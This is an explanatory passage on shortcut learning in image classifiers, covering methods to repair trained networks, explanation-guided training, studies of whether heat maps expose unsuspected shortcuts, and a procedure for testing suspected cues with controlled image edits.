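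Randomising a cue works only if the edited images are correct. With only the backgrounds randomised, accuracy on the hardest combination was 93.4%, but it dropped to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class and kept the old label. Edits made by a generative model rarely damaged the bird, but across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background to the other kind. On the original Waterbirds dataset, generative edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with about 94% for exact edits.

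### Repairing a network that is already trained

The combined treatment of Li and colleagues, in the last row of the table above, uses a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and another for unaltered images, so that one set of weights doesn't have to handle them all. Another small classifier estimates which kind a new image most resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly. It was the only method in their ImageNet comparison that did not increase reliance on any cue, but it requires knowing the cues in advance and being able to generate examples of each.

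SpuFix, from Neuhaus and colleagues, needs no training of this kind. Their analysis splits a class's logit into a constant plus the contributions of the feature combinations. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of each spurious combination whenever it is positive. If a feeder adds 4 to the logit for "hummingbird", SpuFix lowers that logit by 4. The method requires full white-box access, and transferring the fix to another network also requires the original training images.

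SpuFix raised the robust ResNet-50's score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of that loss is arguably an improvement. For example, the crop leaves the puck out of certain validation photos of hockey pucks, which the network had classified correctly only because of the surroundings. On ConvNeXt-L, the score rose only from 0.803 to 0.819, with no loss of accuracy. The spurious combinations came from the robust network, so they may match other networks' features less well.

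Achara and colleagues also edit features inside a trained network, weakening those in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening those in regions linked to the task. On Waterbirds, this reduced the accuracy gap between a ResNet-50's best and worst groups from 24.2 to 18.8 points and raised overall accuracy by 3.7 points. On skin lesions, the gap shrank by 1.0 point, which was less than the variation between training runs. Their method also requires a reference network trained on balanced data. On Waterbirds, that network had a gap of only 3 points, so anyone who can train it would do better to use it directly.

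### Does training for better heat maps change behaviour?

Explanation-guided learning trains a network to produce heat maps that people approve of. A typical version adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pixels outside the object}} a$$

Here $a$ is a pixel's share of the heat map, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping the map on the object is meant to make the network base its answers on the object too. Training needs white-box access because the map has to be computed from gradients.

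Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole picture. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, then tested them on images in which the shortcut was random.

Training on the heat maps raised the share of the map that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average, but it raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. A simpler method used the same clothing outlines to make extra training images, replacing everything outside the clothing with a uniform colour, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These are best-case figures, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts.

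A gradient map measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can improve without a matching change in the network's behaviour. Suppose the corner square has strength $p$ and adds $\min(1, 5p)$ to the class score. At $p = 1$, a slightly weaker square makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the corner blank. Removing the square still lowers the score by 1. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut.

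The maps from other methods are consistent with this explanation. Training improved gradient-based maps most, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps improved by a smaller amount and not as consistently. These three methods hide whole regions, so flattening the gradient at one point is less likely to make their maps misleading.

Showing the networks either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone gives more direct evidence. Training on isolated clothing shifted the networks towards the clothing most consistently, particularly when the shortcut was a corner square or a background that nearly always matched the class. It worked less well for the tint, which also colours the clothing and so remains when the background is removed.

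## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Heat maps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but mainly when the cue is visible in the images someone inspects. For example, heat maps for a ResNet-50 highlighted the Chinese watermark in ImageNet's carton images. In tests with planted shortcuts, heat maps were of little use for detecting the shortcut in images without the cue, and they sometimes highlighted a cue that the model ignored.

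### Wolves in the snow

In the best-known success, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network, not a ResNet-50 or VGG. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

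The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier had misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

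| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but this was an easy case. Almost half of the students had already thought of snow, and the two mistakes were strong hints. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from being asked the same question again. The classifier was also unusually simple, whereas an ImageNet network uses many cues at once. With 20 photos and features from an early layer, it had little chance to learn what a wolf looks like, so LIME had little besides the snow to highlight.

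Ribeiro and colleagues also asked online workers without expertise in machine learning to choose the better of two text classifiers. Both sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", but one relied partly on headers and authors' names. That classifier was more accurate on ordinary test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%). After comparing explanations, most of the workers chose the classifier that was more accurate on the web pages. Shortcuts are easier to spot in text than in photos, though, because people can easily recognise a highlighted word as irrelevant, while a highlighted patch of a photo doesn't show whether its colour, texture or shape mattered.

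### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ask what happens when the person checking the model doesn't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a ResNet-50 that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image.

To create models like this, they altered the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a cue (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class only. They used a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50.

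They then checked that each model had really learned the shortcut. The check starts with images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to some other class. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, and $c$ is the class that had the cue in training, the spurious score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\bigr]$$

The score is the fraction of these images that switch to class $c$ when the cue is added. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This classification provides a known answer to compare the heat maps with.

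Three measures compare the maps, using the image-similarity measure SSIM:

- The known-signal measure takes a shortcut model's maps for images with the cue and compares them with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a shortcut model's maps with a normal model's maps on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because the maps of the faulty model look normal.
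- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the maps look alike although only one model uses the cue. A variant compares the normal model's maps with the ideal map.

The table shows the results for the tag with two of the four methods tested. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients mostly gave results similar to those of plain gradients.

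| Measure | Gradients: bone age | Gradients: knees | Gradients: dogs | Guided Backprop: bone age | Guided Backprop: knees | Guided Backprop: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

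Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. By that scale, the maps marked the tag when it was present and the model relied on it. But they also marked it for models that ignored it, so a bright spot on the tag was no evidence that the model used it. For the dogs, the gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of the shortcut models (0.71).

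The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of the shortcut on images without the tag. Yet for three of the four methods the values lie between 0.32 and 0.42, around the top of their own "weak" range, so the maps of faulty and normal models did differ. This difference might be only the usual variation between two training runs, which comparing the maps of two normal models would test. In any case, an engineer with a single model has no normal one to compare it with. Guided Backprop scored high on everything, which fits its failure in the randomisation tests.

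When the cue was a blurred background, the known-signal measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps failed even on images that contained the cue. At best, a heat map could have marked the whole background, and the viewer would still have had to guess that the blur mattered rather than the objects in the background.

An auditor could realistically inspect only images that lack the cue. For example, one who made heat maps only for ImageNet's validation photos of cartons would never have seen the Chinese watermark.

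The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), however, reports a test that added a white square to the corner of training images of automobiles. On images with the square, the gradient map peaked on it 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100%. On images without the square, the maps still peaked in the empty corner 56% and 92% of the time. This makes some sense, because a model trained this way can also use the square's absence as evidence. A bright spot on an empty corner would make most people suspicious, even if they had never thought of white squares. But this only works if the shortcut feature always appears in the same place.

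### What carries over to black-box maps

All of these methods need gradients, so the results apply to black-box maps only by analogy. The failure on clean images should mostly also occur with black-box maps, because a method that hides parts of an image can't hide a tag that isn't there. False alarms may be rarer, because hiding a tag that the model ignores should leave the class score unchanged, apart from any effect of the mask itself.

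A black-box method might also accidentally find a cue that is missing from the image. Suppose a model has learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". An occlusion method that uses a white fill adds that square when it covers the corner, and the score for "automobile" jumps. In the same way, a blurred fill could expose a model that relies on blur. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to try several fills and to look for increases in the score of any class, as well as decreases in the score of the top class.

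### Did the explanations change people's minds?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter did not know the field. In the blinded half of the design, participants did not know that the model might use a spurious cue. The other participants were warned. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV importance scores for named concepts, or the training images that most influenced the answer. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

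| | Normal model, blinded | Shortcut model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper's verdict is that blinded participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. But all three explanations lowered the blinded rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks each result as statistically significant. These findings are compatible because 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants became less enthusiastic about the model without advising against it.

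Whether that counts as failure depends on what the explanation is for. A neutral rating won't stop a hospital from using a faulty model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV have some value as a first screening, because people rated the faulty model below the normal one when they saw either explanation, and not when they saw predictions alone. People who saw the influential training images rated both models 3, so those images seem to have made them more sceptical in general. "Ineffective" is a little too strong for the blinded SmoothGrad result.

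These medians are too coarse to support much more than that. People who were warned but given no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise. A rating also doesn't show whether someone had found the tag or just felt uneasy. Only warned participants with TCAV gave a median rating below the midpoint, and TCAV tests concepts that a person has named in advance.

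### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that heat maps contain plenty of information about unknown shortcuts, but in a form that people often can't see. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which predicts from a heat map whether the model that produced it had a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

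If the second classifier were perfect, its average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the maps of shortcut models differ from those of normal models. It is 0 if the two sets of maps follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the trained classifiers weren't good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5.

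They used integrated gradients on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites (flat) and 3dshapes (solid). The "hard cases" in the table are images without the cue, from classes whose training images never had it.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hard cases | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
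| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the hard cases on 3dshapes, a person would see nothing unusual in the maps. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a model extracts features even for unrelated classes.

It isn't clear how an auditor could use this. The second classifier needs maps from dozens of models known to have the same shortcut, so whoever trains it must already know the shortcut. A detector trained on squares and stripes would be more useful if it also recognised models that rely on, say, a watermark. Real photographs are also much more varied than these shapes, and integrated gradients need white-box access.

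Their criticism of the SSIM measures is more convincing. They drew artificial heat maps for an imaginary explanation method, some ideal and some pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, they scored 0.991 and 0.996. The second classifier separated them easily, with an accuracy of 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues, however, found that two images of random noise had an SSIM close to zero. The result probably depends on how strong the noise is and how much of the ideal map is blank. Labels such as "weak" and "high" therefore mean little without a baseline from maps of the same kind.

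### Newer tests with planted shortcuts

Hide and Seek, the method that hides named concepts such as "eyeglasses", comes closer to black-box use. Tokas and colleagues tested it by adding coloured blocks, a different colour for each class, to 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the training images, and training a classifier at each level. As the blocks became more common, the classifiers relied on them more and became less accurate on images without blocks than on images with them.

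The importance of real concepts should fall at the same time, and it did. The average score of 26 concepts on photos of faces had a correlation of 0.85 with the accuracy gap, and the average score of 103 concepts on everyday scenes had a correlation of 0.82. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. "Coloured block" was not among the concepts, so the method detected a shortcut that nobody had named, but it didn't show what the shortcut was or where it was. An auditor with only one model would also need to know what average score is normal.

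A long list of concepts can also help by testing cues that nobody would have singled out. Tokas and colleagues hid 79 kinds of object in photos of people and measured how the captions from ten captioning models changed. Ties were, unsurprisingly, among the 20 objects that most favoured male words in nine of the models. Toasters, which few people would have thought to test, were among them in eight, although an object would make the top 20 by chance only about a quarter of the time. The search still can't find a cue that isn't on the list.

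In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to draw heat maps that score well on deletion and insertion. The trained network produces a map in a single pass, without running the classifier. They then fine-tuned the classifier, a vision transformer, on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%.

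At first the maps marked ordinary features of the photo instead of the circle, because the map-drawing network had learned from the original classifier. The circle appeared only after a few rounds of adjustment with the altered classifier's gradients, so finding it required white-box access and photos containing the circle. Schinagl and colleagues illustrate this with example pictures but give no detection rate. The unadjusted maps show that a learned explainer can produce a sharp, plausible map of a model that is no longer in use. This matters for a network like ResNet-50, which exists with several sets of weights.

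### Do heat maps help people judge a classifier's answers?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested a more everyday use of heat maps. They asked 320 lay people whether the label that a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave an image was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best preserve the class score. Others also saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class. Another group saw maps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a photo without using the classifier.

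| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Noticeable-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, and maps unrelated to the classifier worked about as well as maps that explained it. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people perform significantly worse. A heat map usually covers the dog's body whether the label is right or wrong, so it doesn't help someone who can't tell the breeds apart.

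These test sets contained equal numbers of correct answers, ordinary mistakes and mistakes caused by adversarial changes to the image. Heat maps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the unaltered photos to match their real frequencies. On ImageNet, people reached 84.79% accuracy with the confidence score alone and up to 88.77% with a heat map, against 80.79% for a simple rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence. One possible reason is that most explanations made people more inclined to accept the classifier's label, which helps when most labels are right but makes faults harder to find.

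Experts did not do better with heat maps. Five researchers using Grad-CAM scored 68.00% on average, and six shown similar training images scored 76.67%, though these groups are very small. Scores in the pointing game hardly predicted how well people did with a heat map.

Predicting a model's output is harder, and heat maps have not helped much with that either. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In the test of structured attention graphs described earlier, students with a Grad-CAM map predicted the network's preference barely better than chance.

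JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* summarizes more encouraging results from three studies of people who used an AI system to decide which mushrooms were safe to pick. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and better decisions. The benefit of an explanation seems to depend a good deal on the task and what the viewer already knows.

None of this directly measures how well people find shortcuts. A shortcut often produces the right answer, so someone who is good at spotting wrong labels can still miss it.

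### From a suspicion to a test

A heat map is most useful as a source of hypotheses. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected cue by making maps for images that contain it and for the class it favours. Their maps also marked tags that models ignored, so the next step should be an experiment on the cue itself. The procedure below uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

**Looking at many maps, including some for training images, makes an unsuspected shortcut easier to find.** If a cue appears in a fraction $p$ of a class's photos, the chance that at least one of $n$ photos contains it is $1-(1-p)^n$. A bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photos, so ten photos will include one about 80% of the time. For a cue in 1% of the photos, even 50 photos give only a 39% chance. The classifier's mistakes are especially worth checking, as the husky in the snow shows.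 Training images help because a cue may be missing from the validation set, though an outside auditor may not have access to them.

Writing down the cue and the class makes a suspected shortcut testable. For example, a test could show that "snow raises the score for 'wolf'" is wrong, but "the model looks at the background" is too vague to test.

A suspected cue can be tested by collecting photos with and without it. For the wolves, this means wolves with snow, wolves without it, huskies with snow and huskies without it. Comparing only wolves in snow with huskies on grass can't separate the effect of the animal from that of the background. Real photos avoid the artefacts of editing, but snowy photos also differ from others in brightness and colour, so a difference in scores is only a strong hint that the classifier uses snow.

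**Change the cue and nothing else.** Add it to some photos, remove it from others, and make a control edit of the same size in the same place. If $S_c$ is the logit of the suspected class, the average effect over $n$ photos is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[S_c(x_i \text{ with cue}) - S_c(x_i \text{ with control edit})\bigr]$$

Suppose that adding a hospital tag changes the predicted label to "pre-puberty" on 90 of 100 X-rays, and a grey rectangle in the same place does so on 5. Most of the changes are then due to the tag's content, not just to altering that part of the image. The logits matter too, because a cue can raise the "pre-puberty" score on every image without changing any image's top label.

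Showing the cue without the object exposes a shortcut immediately, as in the tests on cartons and hummingbirds. Removing the cue can miss the shortcut, because the object alone may be enough for the label, as with the cow in the meadow.

A negative result is convincing only if the experiment used enough photos. If adding the cue changes the classifier's prediction on none of 20 photos, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With none of 100, the limit drops to 3%. Even then, the experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts that nobody thought to test.
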